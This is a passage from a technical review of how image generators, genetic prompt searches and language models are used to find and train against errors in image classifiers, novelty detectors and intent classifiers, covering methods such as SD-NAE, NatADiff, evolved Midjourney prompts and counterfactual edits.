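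*Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes SynOOD, the closest of these methods to EvG. A language model lists the background objects in an inlier photograph, such as the bamboo around a panda, and an image generator repaints the picture with those objects as its subject. SynOOD then follows the gradient of a novelty score to change the new picture so that a detector rates it as less novel. EvG has the same objective, but SynOOD uses the pictures to train a second detector, based on CLIP. That training reduced FPR@95 on ImageNet by 11% compared with existing methods.

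Validity is a bigger concern here than with house numbers. The score favors pictures that resemble the inliers, and the easiest way for a picture to resemble a panda photograph is to still show part of the panda. If it does, the detector learns to flag an inlier.

Similar searches have targeted detectors of AI-generated images, which separate synthetic pictures from real photographs and do not measure novelty. *Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection* (2025) reports a search over a generator's starting noise that fooled such a detector from 164 of 200 starting points within 50 steps. Cao, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Detectors Fail*, adjusted the generator itself to fool a detector and then retrained the detector on the results. The first round raised the detector's average accuracy by 14.6 percentage points, but the next two added only 1.3 and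 0.7. Every picture from a generator is synthetic whatever it shows, so the correct label is guaranteed in this task, as it is not in novelty detection.

As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published a search through a generator's codes for outliers that a CLIP-based novelty detector accepts. The closest work is the attack by Inkawhich and colleagues, which alters the pixels of random noise. They built their images using two CLIP models and tested them on a third, the most popular on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The detector accepted 69% of the images when the inlier classes were pet breeds and 83% when they were twenty ImageNet classes. They left natural starting images to future work, but expect success to depend on how closely the starting image is related to the target class. A search with a generator could test this directly.

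## Steering diffusion models towards natural-looking errors

The GANs in the searches so far could generate only the kinds of image they were trained on, such as digits, house numbers or faces. Diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion can generate almost anything a user can name, and a search can steer them in two new ways. It can alter the prompt's numerical encoding and leave the denoising alone, or it can keep the prompt and adjust the partly denoised image at each step. (Changing the words of the prompt is a separate method with its own literature.) The attacks built in these two ways target classifiers that have to label every image, with no novelty detector to screen their inputs.

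### Changing the numbers behind one word

A text-to-image model splits the prompt into words or parts of words, called tokens, and looks up a list of numbers for each one, its token embedding. A text encoder combines these lists into the text embedding that guides the denoising. The attack in *SD-NAE* (2023) changes the token embedding of a single word. To get a picture of a cat that the classifier f mislabels, it fixes the starting noise z and the rest of the prompt, then searches for a new embedding e of the word "cat" that minimises

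L(f(G(z, e)), y) + λ · R(e, e₀),

where G(z, e) is the generated image.

The first term, L, rewards a mistake. If the attacker wants a particular wrong label y, L is −log of the classifier's probability for y. If any wrong label is enough, y is "cat" and L is +log of its probability, which falls as the classifier becomes less sure that the picture shows a cat. R measures how far the embedding has moved from the original e₀, and λ sets its weight. R is the only part of the objective that keeps the picture a cat, but *SD-NAE* notes that a short search doesn't need it. The search takes 20 steps with a step size of 0.001, so each number in the embedding can move by only about 0.02.

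The target was ResNet-50, a widely used ImageNet classifier, and the generator was a small version of Stable Diffusion that makes images 128 pixels wide. The researchers began with 100 random ImageNet classes and kept the 25 for which the classifier correctly labelled at least 90% of ordinary generated images. From these they picked ten that are easy to recognise, such as lion, strawberry and forklift. They ran 20 searches per class, each starting from an image that the classifier labelled correctly.

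In 87 of the 200 searches (43.5%), the classifier mislabelled a picture that still showed the intended object. This figure includes a human check, which the researchers did themselves. *SD-NAE* reports no image-quality score or test on other classifiers, and concedes that some pictures looked absurd. The successful pictures differed in colour, background, viewpoint, style and pose, so they mostly show covariate shift.

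Searching over the starting noise instead worked only 10% of the time, and searching over the whole text embedding worked 20% of the time. *SD-NAE* suggests that the gradient weakens as it passes back through all the denoising steps to the noise, whereas the prompt feeds into every step directly. Changes to the whole text embedding may be partly wasted on the meaningless tokens that pad the prompt to a fixed length.

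### Pushing the image at each step

The second approach began with AdvDiff (Dai, Liang and Xiao, 2023), which adds a classifier's gradient for a wrong class to the denoising steps. In *NatADiff*, Collins, French and colleagues (2025) argue that this tends to produce nearly the same picture with a faint pixel pattern added, much like a norm-bounded attack. They wanted visible features to cause the errors, because many real photographs that classifiers get wrong contain something associated with the wrong class. In one of their examples, a classifier labels a school bus beside snowbanks as a snowplow.

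Their illustration is a tiger steered towards "toilet paper". At each denoising step, NatADiff replaces the model's estimate of the noise with

ε̂ = ε₀ + (1 − μ)ω · v_tiger + μρ · v_both − sβ_t · g.

- ε₀ is the model's estimate without a prompt, which keeps the result looking like a picture.
- v_tiger is the change in the estimate when the prompt is "tiger".
- v_both is the change when the prompt is "toilet paper and tiger". This term brings in features of the wrong class.
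- g is the direction that raises the target classifier's confidence in "toilet paper", scaled to length one. It has a minus sign because the model subtracts the estimate. The number s sets its strength, and β_t is the noise level at step t.

In the main experiments, ω and ρ were both 7.5 and μ was 0.2, so the tiger prompt had a weight of 6.0 and the joint prompt 1.5. Nothing in the formula checks whether the picture still shows a tiger, so that depends on the tiger prompt outweighing the other two influences.

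The classifier was not trained on noisy images, so NatADiff first estimates the finished picture as (x_t − β_t ε̂)/α_t. It then gives the classifier several transformed copies of this estimate and averages the outputs before computing g. A fine pixel pattern rarely fools the classifier on all the copies, but a larger feature usually does. With ResNet-50 as the target and randomly chosen wrong classes, using transformed copies raised the average success rate on eight other classifiers from 42% to 52%. During part of the process, NatADiff also adds noise back and repeats a step up to five times so that the diffusion model can correct flaws introduced by the guidance.

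Collins and colleagues attacked three ImageNet classifiers, ResNet-50, Inception-v3 and the much larger ViT-H, using 2,000 images in each experiment. The classifiers mislabelled between 96.9% and 99.6% of the images made to fool them. Attacks on ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 transferred best to other classifiers when the wrong class was the class whose name CLIP rated most similar to the true class. For ViT-H, random wrong classes transferred slightly better, but those images had visible flaws, which probably inflated the figure. With similar classes, images made against ResNet-50 fooled the other eight classifiers 64% of the time on average, compared with 7% for PGD. Two of the eight were adversarially trained but still mislabelled about two thirds of the images.

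Part of that 64% probably has nothing to do with the attack. Collins and colleagues also ran an AdvDiff-style attack with random wrong classes, which fooled ResNet-50 99.6% of the time and the other classifiers 31%. They then had each classifier average its predictions over cropped, rotated and grey copies of the image, which removes most pixel patterns. ResNet-50's error rate fell to 35%, while the average for the others hardly changed, at 30%. The remaining errors are most likely pictures that classifiers would mislabel anyway, because Stable Diffusion drew the object badly or drew something else. *SD-NAE* had to discard 75 of its 100 classes, which supports this explanation. The baseline in the NatADiff tests, an average error rate of 5.7%, comes from real photographs, so it doesn't include such errors. If about 30% is the right baseline for generated pictures, the attack accounts for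 roughly half of the transfer.

The image-quality scores are also hard to interpret. A lower Fréchet inception distance (FID) means two sets of images are more alike. Compared with ImageNet photographs, images from the ResNet-50 attack scored 51.4 when the wrong classes were similar to the true ones and 66.5 when they were random. A baseline set of real photographs scored 58.0, which is worse than the attack's 51.4, so a lower FID does not necessarily mean a more realistic picture.

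A second comparison for the ResNet-50 attack used ImageNet-A, a collection of real photographs that classifiers get wrong. NatADiff's images were closer to this collection than the AdvDiff-style attack's images with random wrong classes (77.3 against 92.4), but slightly further away with similar wrong classes (95.9 against 92.7). In the ResNet-50 attack, the version that transfers best is therefore not the one that most resembles natural errors.

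### Is it still a tiger?

A picture steered from "tiger" towards "toilet paper" can turn out in three ways. It may show a tiger with some papery texture or shape, so the label "toilet paper" is wrong. It may show a tiger next to a roll of toilet paper, so the label is incomplete but describes something in the picture. Or a roll may have replaced the tiger, so the label is correct.

When Collins and colleagues increased μ from 0 to 0.5, the average success rate over all nine classifiers rose from 52% to 70%, and FID improved from 67.7 to 61.7. However, some pictures began to show both objects, and others only the wrong one. Because the automatic measures gave better scores to settings that produced more invalid pictures, the researchers had to choose μ = 0.2 by looking at the results.

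They then showed 60 of the images to 22 people and asked whether each contained the true class, the wrong class or neither. Of the answers, 91% were the true class, 7% the wrong class and 2% neither. The paper describes no option for "both", so someone looking at a tiger beside a roll of toilet paper would presumably have answered "tiger". Under the bird-or-bicycle rules, every judge would also have had to say that the picture definitely contained no toilet paper. The study is good evidence that most of the tigers are recognisable, but not that they are unambiguous.

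It also covered only 148 easily recognised classes, which leaves out many cases where the attack mixes similar classes, such as two breeds of dog. A dog with features of both breeds may have no correct label.

### Attributes, objects and a single label

Later attacks give the search more control over what changes. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SemDiff*, let it adjust only attributes that a person has listed in advance. For each attribute, they train a small network to shift the diffusion model's deepest internal features in the direction of a phrase, for instance from "dog" to "dog with pointed ears of cat". The search then chooses a weight w_i for each attribute by minimising

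−log f(y_wrong | x) − λ₁ log h(y_true | x) + λ₂ Σ|w_i|.

Here f is the target classifier and h is a second classifier that should still predict the true class, a safeguard Song and colleagues also used in their GAN search. The last term penalises large weights, which favours several slight changes over one drastic change. The search edits only the early denoising steps, which determine the picture's overall content.

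SemDiff fooled ResNet-50 in 98.5% of attempts on ImageNet classes, and the transformer classifier ViT in 97.4%, when the attributes were weather and blur. Its FID on ResNet-50 was 29.6, compared with 33.6 for AdvDiff. The weights also indicate which changes caused the error, information that neither SD-NAE nor NatADiff provides.

Whether an altered image keeps its true label depends on which attributes are on the list. Adding fog doesn't change what animal is in the picture, but the attributes for turning a "dog" label into "cat" were happiness and a cat's fur, nose and ears. That attack worked on ResNet-50 95.4% of the time, and a dog with all three cat features might well confuse a person too. The second classifier is a weak safeguard here, because its 99.8% accuracy on ordinary animal photographs is little evidence that it can correctly classify animals that are half dog and half cat.

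*ObjectAdv* (Zhao, Liang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a real photograph and changes only the main object. Stable Diffusion's attention maps record which parts of the image respond to each word of the prompt. ObjectAdv treats the parts that respond strongly to the class name as the object and copies everything else from the original. For most of the denoising, it prompts with the true class, which preserves the layout and the object's shape. For the last few steps, it switches to a closely related class chosen by ChatGPT, so a picture of a lorikeet gets its final details from a prompt for a cockatoo.

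The attack fooled ResNet-50 99.2% of the time. Confining the changes to the object lowered FID from 39.6 to 26.8 and barely reduced the success rate. Some of that improvement is automatic, since the background is still a real photograph. Zhao and colleagues report no human study. An image started as a lorikeet and finished as a cockatoo raises the same doubt as one that mixes two breeds of dog.

An attack's transfer to other classifiers can depend heavily on damaging the picture. DiffAttack, an earlier diffusion-based attack, fooled five other classifiers 62% of the time on average. When only images fairly close to the original in pixel values counted, its rate dropped to 33%, while ObjectAdv's went from 45% to 41%. This filter suits ObjectAdv, which copies most of each photograph. AdvDiff's rate fell from 62% to almost zero, but the filter makes little sense for AdvDiff because its images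 have no original to resemble.

All these attacks need the classifier's gradients, but *Decision-Only Adversarial Editing with Diffusion Models* (Wang and Cullina, 2026) presents a method that needs only the final label.

1. Add random noise to a real photograph, starting at 30% of the way through the diffusion model's noise schedule.
2. Estimate the finished picture in a single step and ask the classifier for its label. Try up to 50 noise patterns until the label changes. If none works, increase the amount of noise.
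3. Adjust the successful pattern to bring the estimate closer to the original photograph, keeping only adjustments that preserve the wrong label.
4. Denoise fully and check the label again. If the mistake has disappeared, repeat from the new picture with less noise.

The single-step estimate avoids a full denoising run for every candidate. The search takes about 1,000 queries and 24 seconds per image. Its images fooled three other classifiers 60% of the time on average. HopSkipJump, a pixel attack that also uses only the predicted label, reached 7% with 5,000 queries.

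| Attack on ResNet-50 | Access to the classifier | Success on ResNet-50 | Average success on other classifiers | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collins and colleagues, random wrong class | Gradients | 96.9% | 52% | 66.5 |
| Collins and colleagues, similar wrong class | Gradients | 99.3% | 64% | 51.4 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Gradients | 99.2% | 45% | 26.8 |
| Wang and Cullina | Final label only | 96.8% | 60% | 68.2 |

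The last two columns allow only a rough comparison, because each group used its own set of other classifiers and calculated FID in its own way. AdvDiff, for example, scored 43.2 in the ObjectAdv tests and 33.6 in the SemDiff tests.

The label-only attack has the weakest protection against changing the object. It succeeded 5% of the time when limited to the first 30% of the noise schedule, 72% at 50% and 94% at 60%. Adding and removing that much noise can alter a picture considerably even without an attack. Wang and Cullina did not ask people what the edited images showed, or measure how often random noise of the same strength changes the label. Some of their successes, and some of the transfer, may therefore come from pictures that no longer show the original object clearly.

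### Aiming at a novelty detector

These attacks produce inliers with wrong labels, so none of the success rates above measures how often a novelty detector misses a novel input. To search for such misses, an attacker would have to change the loss, the subject of the picture and the question the judges answer.

*SD-NAE* proposes, but does not test, the new loss for detectors that use a classifier's highest probability as a sign of familiarity. To make such a detector accept an outlier x, the search makes the classifier confident by minimising −log p(k | x) for any inlier class k. To cause a false alarm, it starts from an inlier and minimises the cross-entropy between the classifier's probabilities and the uniform distribution, which ALOE keeps low on training outliers. Against a detector based on feature distance, the loss would be the distance to the k-th nearest training image. The label-only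 method would hardly need to change, because a detector's decision to accept or flag a picture is already a yes-or-no answer.

The prompt has to name something outside the inlier classes. For a traffic-sign system, it could be "cat", and the search could then change the embedding of that word until the detector accepts the picture. NatADiff's joint prompt would also name the wrong class, as in "stop sign and cat", which makes the model more likely to draw a stop sign. The detector would then be right to accept the picture, so an attacker would do better to set μ to zero and rely on the gradient alone.

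The judges' task also becomes harder. For a classifier attack, they must confirm that a picture shows a tiger and nothing that would justify the other label. For a miss, they must confirm that it shows none of the inlier classes, even in the background. This is quick for traffic signs, but for ImageNet it means ruling out a thousand classes, the problem that led Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein to inspect their whole test set by eye. False alarms are easier to judge because people only have to confirm that the inlier is still there, although they would still need to decide whether the detector ought to accept a stop sign in an odd style.

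### Training detectors on generated outliers

Developers can also use generated outliers to train a detector, usually by teaching a classifier to be unsure about them, as in outlier exposure. Outliers that look nothing like the inliers teach it little, so the generator has to aim for difficult ones. BOOD does this by crossing the boundary between two inlier classes. SONA edits an inlier photograph so that the object changes while much of the setting stays, which stops the detector from relying on the background. The 2025 method called GOOD steers the denoising as NatADiff does, but away from the inliers. (It has no connection with the certified detector of the same name that Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein published in 2020.)

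Validity matters here too, because an invalid picture becomes a wrong training example. An image just across the boundary between "cat" and "dog" may be a dog. If dogs are inliers, the detector then learns to flag them.

If a novelty detector is trained on generated outliers, testing it on more pictures from the same generator makes it look better than it is. Suppose a developer trains it with photographs of traffic signs as inliers and generated cats as outliers. Because only the cats are synthetic, the detector can separate the two groups perfectly by detecting some trace of the generator, such as unusually smooth textures, without learning anything about cats. It would then flag every newly generated cat but might still accept a photograph of a cat.

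Gaps in what the generator can produce cause a similar problem. If it never draws cats from behind, they will be missing from both the training set and the test set, and the score will not reflect the detector's failure to reject them. Using the same steering method for both sets narrows the test further, since resistance to one fixed attack is weak evidence of resistance to the next, as Dunn and colleagues found with GANs.

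Real photographs of outliers avoid both problems if they come from a source not used in training. Generated pictures of inliers are a useful extra check, because a detector that accepts photographs of stop signs but flags generated ones has probably learned to recognise the generator's output.

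## Searching through wording: evolved image prompts and machine-written queries

The SD-NAE attack fools a classifier by changing the numbers that represent the word "cat", so people can't read what changed. A search that changes the words instead returns each failure with a description, such as a green dog stretching in fog. Researchers have run such searches against image classifiers that had to label every picture. They have also had language models write requests to test novelty detectors, in this case text systems that should reject unfamiliar requests.

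### Breeding prompts

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Natural Language Induced Adversarial Images*, searched for prompts that make an image generator draw animals that a classifier misidentifies. Their template fixes the animal and leaves seven gaps, for number, colour, appearance, gesture, background, weather and viewing angle. It also specifies that the animal faces forward and takes up most of the scene. Each gap has its own word list, and the one for weather contains sunny, rainy, cloudy, snowy, windy, foggy, stormy and humid. To adapt the method to another subject, such as vehicles, they gave GPT-4 their lists as an example and asked for similar ones.

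There is nothing halfway between "sunny" and "foggy", so the search has no gradient to follow. The generator, Midjourney, is also a commercial product that keeps its weights private. Zhu and colleagues therefore used a genetic algorithm, which needs only a score for each prompt. The score, called fitness, is

F(p) = ASR(p) + 0.1 · SEM(p).

ASR(p), the attack success rate, is the share of the prompt's images that the classifier mislabels. SEM(p) is the CLIP similarity between the images and a plain phrase such as "a photo of a cat", and is included so that the images still show a cat.

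1. Fill the gaps at random to make 20 prompts for each animal.
2. Generate images from every prompt and compute its fitness.
3. Pick pairs of parents, with fitter prompts more likely to be picked. Build each child by taking every word from one parent or the other at random. This is crossover.
4. Give each word in the child a 1% chance of changing to another word from the same list. This is mutation.
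5. Pick the survivors, again favouring fitter prompts.
6. Delete two random words of the least fit prompt from the lists, and repeat for up to eight generations.

In an invented example with two cat prompts, the classifier mislabels seven of the first prompt's eight images, and their CLIP similarity averages 0.27, so the prompt's fitness is 0.875 + 0.027 = 0.902. The classifier mislabels five of the second prompt's eight images, and their similarity averages 0.29, so its fitness is 0.654. If the fitness scores of all 20 prompts add up to 10, the first prompt has a 9.0% chance of being picked as a parent each time, and the second has a 6.5% chance.

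| Gap | First parent | Second parent | Child after crossover | Child after mutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | two | one | two | two |
| Colour | green | white | green | green |
| Appearance | wearing a hat | wearing clothes | wearing clothes | wearing clothes |
| Gesture | stretching | sitting | stretching | stretching |
| Background | grass | beach | beach | street |
| Weather | sunny | foggy | foggy | foggy |
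| View | from the side | from above | from the side | from the side |

Each of the seven words in a child prompt has a 1% chance of mutating, so only about 7% of children have any mutation. The algorithm therefore mostly recombines words from its first 20 prompts.

### Green, foggy and stretching

Zhu and colleagues used each method to make images of ten animals and ran ResNet101, a classifier trained on ImageNet, on those images. They repeated the experiment with a version fine-tuned on a balanced set of images of the same animals.

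| Prompts | Errors, ImageNet-trained ResNet101 | Errors, fine-tuned ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ("generate an image of dog") | 4.1% | 1.0% |
| Random words | 36.5% | 29.3% |
| Combinatorial testing | 37.6% | 31.5% |
| Evolved words | 84.7% | 85.7% |

Random words already cause many errors, so part of the effect comes from asking for odd pictures. The search added most for chickens, where random words fooled the ImageNet-trained network 3.0% of the time and evolved words 77.2%. However, the comparison is biased towards the evolved prompts because the search could choose from up to 160 prompts (20 in each of eight generations), while the random method got only 20 and kept them all. Keeping the best 20 of 160 random prompts would show how much breeding adds beyond selection alone.

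To learn which words caused the errors, Zhu and colleagues counted the words behind 198 misclassified images from their most successful prompts. "Green" filled the colour gap in 61.0% of cases, "stretching" the gesture gap in 53.3%, and "two" the number gap in 50.5%. "Foggy" and "humid" together filled the weather gap in 81.8%. These counts don't prove that a word causes errors, because prompts in one population share ancestors and a harmless word can spread alongside a harmful one. Zhu and colleagues therefore wrote 12 new prompts that combined the frequent words, and the classifier mislabelled 72.9% of the 48 resulting images. The frequent words cause errors in combination, but this test doesn't show which of them matter.

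They also tested real photographs, which rules out the generator as the source of the errors. ResNet101 mislabelled 21 of 50 photographs (42.0%) found by searching Google for phrases such as "A cat is stretching" and "A horse in a foggy day", compared with 7 of 50 (14.0%) found with random words. The difference is unlikely to be chance, but fog can also hide an animal from people, so some of those photographs may be hard for anyone to label. "Green", the most frequent word, would be difficult to test this way because few real animals are green.

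The same words raised a race classifier's error rate from 25.0% to 53.3%. That result is harder to interpret because a generated person has no race other than the one named in the prompt, so the label can't be checked independently.

### CLIP as the judge

An image generator given the prompt "cat" may not draw a cat. *FineGRAIN*, a 2025 benchmark, lists 27 ways in which image generators fail to follow a prompt, so a prompt is not a reliable label. In Zhu and colleagues' search, the only safeguard is the CLIP term, which has a weight of just 0.1. *CLIPScore* (2021), which rates image captions using the same kind of similarity, reports values generally between roughly zero and 0.4, according to a passage quoted in *Faster Diffusion* (2023). If the similarity stays in that range, the CLIP term can add at most about 0.04 to the fitness, while one more mislabelled image out of eight adds 0.125.

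Suppose one prompt produces eight pictures of fog with no visible cat. All eight count as misclassified, and the CLIP similarity is 0.15, so the prompt's fitness is 1.015. Another prompt produces eight clear pictures of cats with a similarity of 0.30, and the classifier mislabels seven of them. Its fitness is 0.905, so the algorithm ranks it below the fog prompt.

In a separate test, Zhu and colleagues ran the search with and without the CLIP term, stopping once the success rate passed 70%. Ten volunteers then rated how strongly 50 images from each version showed the intended animal, on a scale from 1 to 10. The average was 8.1 with the term and 3.3 without it. Without the term, the search had counted pictures that barely showed the animal as classifier errors, which is a risk for any search of this kind. The high score with the term is reassuring but puzzling, because a term with so little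 weight should hardly change which prompts survive. Perhaps the software scales the similarity differently from the printed formula. The volunteers also rated the presence of a given animal, which is an easier test for the images to pass than having volunteers name what they saw.

CLIP's scores are questionable on pictures like these. Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, repeated the search with an open generator called Z-Image and tested vision-language models on 1,000 of the images. CLIP models picked the right animal for only 38.25% of them. SigLIP2, a newer model of the same type, did better, so at least some of the pictures probably show the intended animal and CLIP misclassifies them. The fitness formula cannot reveal such errors because it includes only the similarity to the right name. A picture meant to show a cat can match "cat" at 0.27, which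 seems acceptable, but CLIP will still classify it as a sheep if it matches "sheep" at 0.29.

Text in an image can also mislead CLIP. Jia and colleagues found that it drew the model's attention away from the object, so a picture of a sheep beside a sign reading "cat" might get a high score.

### A minivan in the snow

A second classifier can be a more informative check than CLIP. Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023), in *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, searched prompts a year before Zhu and colleagues, using combinatorial testing instead of evolution. For pictures of minivans, they listed viewpoints, sizes, colours, weather conditions and backgrounds. They tested 1,230 of the 18,720 possible combinations, chosen so that any three words from different lists appeared together at least once, and made 16 images for each.

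One of the worst prompts asked for a rear view of a small orange minivan in front of a snowy forest. A vision transformer misclassified 300 of 1,000 such pictures as snowploughs, although changing only one feature at a time had not caused this error. Metzen and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that snowploughs are often orange and photographed in snow, and a rear view doesn't show that the plough is missing.

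On the same prompt, a network called VGG16 made this mistake for 25% of the pictures and another, ConvNeXt-B, for only 1%. If the generator had really drawn snowploughs, ConvNeXt-B would have labelled more of the pictures that way. There is no similar evidence that Zhu and colleagues' images show what they were meant to show. The images evolved against a ResNet also fooled eleven other classifiers between 86% and 92% of the time. The classifiers may all share a weakness, but they would also agree if the animal were hard to find in the pictures.

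Metzen and colleagues also ranked prompts by the classifier's median confidence over the 16 images, so that a few badly drawn images could not determine a prompt's rank. The median would not help if most of the 16 showed something other than a minivan.

Finally, they collected 16 real photographs that matched the snowy description. ConvNeXt-B misclassified six of them as snowploughs, although it had classified 99% of the generated ones correctly. The sample is small, but the result suggests that generated pictures can understate a weakness as well as exaggerate it.

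Both studies tested classifiers that could not abstain, so they found mislabelled inliers rather than misses. To use the genetic algorithm against a novelty detector, an attacker would name an outlier in the template, as in the diffusion attacks, and set the fitness to the share of images that the detector accepts.

### Requests that an assistant should turn away

An intent classifier sorts user requests into a fixed list of intents, such as checking a balance or booking a flight. It must also recognise requests that fit none of them, which makes it a novelty detector for sentences. *DROID* (2025) uses a typical rule, returning the most probable intent if its probability reaches a threshold and otherwise treating the request as out of scope.

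*An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (2019) describes the standard test requests, which people wrote. The collection has 150 intents and 1,200 out-of-scope queries. Some of these queries were crowd workers' failed attempts to write a request for a listed intent. Others came from tasks based on topics from sites such as Quora and Wikipedia. When the task called for out-of-scope queries, only about 69% of the results were out of scope, and someone who knew the intents well had to find the rest.

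An out-of-scope request is harder to reject when it shares vocabulary with the listed intents. For example, a banking assistant with an intent for freezing an account should reject "how do I freeze leftover soup?", even though the query contains the word "freeze". *Generating Hard-Negative Out-of-Scope Data with ChatGPT for Intent Classification* (2024) presents five collections of such queries, all machine-written. Three intent classifiers rejected these queries less reliably than ordinary out-of-scope ones. Training on the hard queries improved the rejection of both kinds.

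These are misses by a novelty detector, unlike the mislabelled animals, provided the queries really are out of scope. If a tester uses 100 presumed outliers without checking them, and 31 are in scope (roughly the share in the 2019 crowd tasks), a perfect detector will accept those 31 and appear to miss 31% of outliers.

Language models make similar mistakes. In *Can Your Model Tell a Negation from an Implicature?* (2024), for example, researchers asked GPT-4 to negate a question about whether the airline Delta has restrictions on carry-on bags. GPT-4 wrote a question about whether there are *no* restrictions, which belongs to the same intent. The researchers then wrote negated intents by hand and told the model which one to aim for.

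Another kind of search edits an existing text instead of writing a new one. Singh and Brownlee (2026), in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, use a genetic algorithm that swaps words for others with similar word vectors until a text classifier's prediction changes. The edited text is supposed to keep its original label, as in a norm-bounded attack on an image. But words can't be changed by tiny amounts as pixels can. Words used in similar contexts, such as "good" and "bad", often have similar vectors, so a single swap can reverse the meaning. Singh and Brownlee's method also changes almost twice as many words as the two attacks they compared it with.

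More recent tests are designed around the ways a request can fall outside a system's knowledge. *CoverSynth* (2026) tests systems that answer questions from a collection of documents. A language model writes questions that the documents cannot answer because they lack the relevant person or thing, property, condition, period or scope. For example, a collection of this year's tax rules cannot answer a question about the rates ten years ago. The system should abstain and explain why.

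General-purpose language models do not yet fully handle hard requests of this kind. *Reject or Not?* (2025) tested them on requests that a smart-home voice assistant should reject. Better instructions raised accuracy on the hard cases by about 10 percentage points, but the paper concludes that practical use would still need further training on the task or a way to retrieve extra information.

Machine-written queries of this kind are usually a harder fixed test set rather than a search, because the language model writes them without using the detector's scores. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, show how using scores can help, though they tested reward models, which rate chatbots' answers and do not measure novelty. One method, which asked a language model to rewrite answers according to named attributes, found poor answers that the reward model rated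 too highly but failed to find good answers that it rated too low.

Their own method found both. It builds an answer piece by piece. A language model proposes likely continuations, and the search picks one that pushes the rating in the wrong direction but still reads naturally. The same method could write out-of-scope requests by picking words that lower the novelty score, although the requests would still need to be checked to make sure they were out of scope.

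### Outliers written for training

A language model that can write test outliers can also write training outliers. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025) used Llama 3 70B to write them for detecting toxic comments and harmful chatbot answers. To get outliers close to the inliers, they included real inliers in the prompt as examples. To get distant ones, they had the model write a few examples and then imitate them. They filtered out invalid, repetitive, very short and very long texts, then trained a smaller language model with "outlier" as an extra class. The table gives FPR@95, and its third column shows the best of four scores that use no training outliers.

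| Inliers | Outliers | No training outliers | Machine-written training outliers | Real training outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online comments | Maths problems | 96.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Online comments | Film reviews | 61.9% | 10.2% | 0.1% |
| Online comments | ToxiGen (toxic and harmless statements) | 83.8% | 12.7% | 4.8% |
| Chatbot answers, one type of harm | Two other types of harm | 89.7% | 55.8% | 22.0% |
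| Chatbot answers, one type of harm | Another two types of harm | 91.7% | 66.4% | 50.6% |

Machine-written outliers help in every row, but much less when the outliers resemble the inliers. In the fourth row, the detector still accepts more than half of the outliers, and its accuracy in labelling the inliers fell from 83.5% to 68.9%. The zeros are also less impressive than they look, because the language model appears to have written outliers of the kind each test used, such as maths problems for the maths test, and a designer rarely knows that kind in advance. Some of the learning did carry over, since a detector trained on toxic statements and maths problems caught all the programming problems in another test.

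As with generated images, the detector may learn to recognise machine writing instead of outliers. ToxiGen is itself machine-written, so this may improve the results in its row. Film reviews and maths problems written by people provide a better test. *Fence* (2026) describes a check in which a language model must pick out the synthetic text from a pair. The model's instructions list generic wording and missing technical detail among the signs of synthetic text.

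Using machine-written text for both classes removes that shortcut, but the training data still differs from what real users write. *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (2024) describes a detector of off-topic requests trained without any real ones. The paper acknowledges that synthetic requests may not represent real behaviour, especially in several languages, and that "off-topic" means little for an assistant with a very open-ended purpose.

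DROID creates some of its training outliers by averaging the features of requests with different intents and labeling each mixture out of scope. This takes little compute, but no sentence corresponds to a mixture, so nobody can read the mixture and check whether the label is right.

Language models can also help image detectors by naming outlier classes. A strong CLIP match to one of these names raises an image's novelty score. In *Vision Also You Need*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that such methods rely too heavily on text. For distant outliers, they use an image generator to draw a proposed outlier, then give the picture to a multimodal language model, which suggests more names.

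Using the pictures lowered the average FPR@95 across four inlier collections only slightly, from 1.65% with text alone to 1.43%. A simple score that used no outlier names reached 1.59%. The pictures helped most with food photographs and not at all with birds. These outliers were already easy to detect, so the test can show only small differences between methods.

### What words leave out

A failure found through wording is easier to act on than one found as a latent code. A developer who learns that a classifier confuses orange minivans in snow with snowploughs can look for real photographs of such minivans, confirm the problem and add them to the training data. Yoon and colleagues, by contrast, had to look through the images their GAN search returned and guess what they had in common. However, a prompt only describes what somebody asked for. Pictures made with the word "foggy" may also be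 greyer and have less contrast, and either could be the real cause of the failure.

The template and its lists limit what the search can find. Zhu and colleagues' template always specifies an animal facing forward, so the search could hardly find an error that depends on a rear view, as the snowplough error did. Letting a language model extend the lists, or freely edit a photograph's caption, widens the search to whatever the model generates.

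Some visual features have no convenient name. Metzen and colleagues give the example of images that share a geometric layout. If a detector accepts any outlier whose edges form a certain pattern, a search through prompts might produce such an image by chance, but the prompt would not explain the failure, and varying its words would not reliably reproduce it. They mention textual inversion as one remedy, which learns a new token from example images. The search can then use a concept that English has no word for, but people can't read the resulting description. SD-NAE's altered word embeddings have the same advantage and drawback.

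Text detectors take words as input, so a search through wording won't miss a feature just because the feature has no name. It can still miss inputs that people type but a language model tends not to write, such as misspellings, half-finished sentences and two requests run together.

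## Editing one thing in a real photograph

If a classifier labels a generated picture of an orange minivan in the snow as a snowplough, the cause could be the colour, the snow or a flaw in the picture. A counterfactual edit narrows the possibilities by changing one stated feature of a real photograph and leaving the rest as it was. If the classifier's answer changes, that points to the edited feature. In practice, image editors often change other things as well, and an edit is only useful as a test if somebody catches these unintended changes.

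*LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) automated such edits to test image classifiers. The classifiers had to label every picture, with no novelty detector to screen the pictures first.

### From huskies to schnauzers

One ImageNet photograph shows huskies pulling a sled, and the classifier ResNet-50 correctly labels it "dog sled". LANCE replaces the huskies with schnauzers in five steps.

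1. A captioning model, BLIP-2, describes the photograph in a sentence that mentions the huskies.
2. A language model changes "huskies" to "schnauzers" and keeps the other words.
3. LANCE runs Stable Diffusion backwards to find the starting noise that would produce this photograph. This is inversion.
4. Stable Diffusion makes a new picture from the same noise and the new caption.
5. Filters discard edits that seem to have failed.

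With schnauzers in front of the sled, ResNet-50 no longer recognised it.

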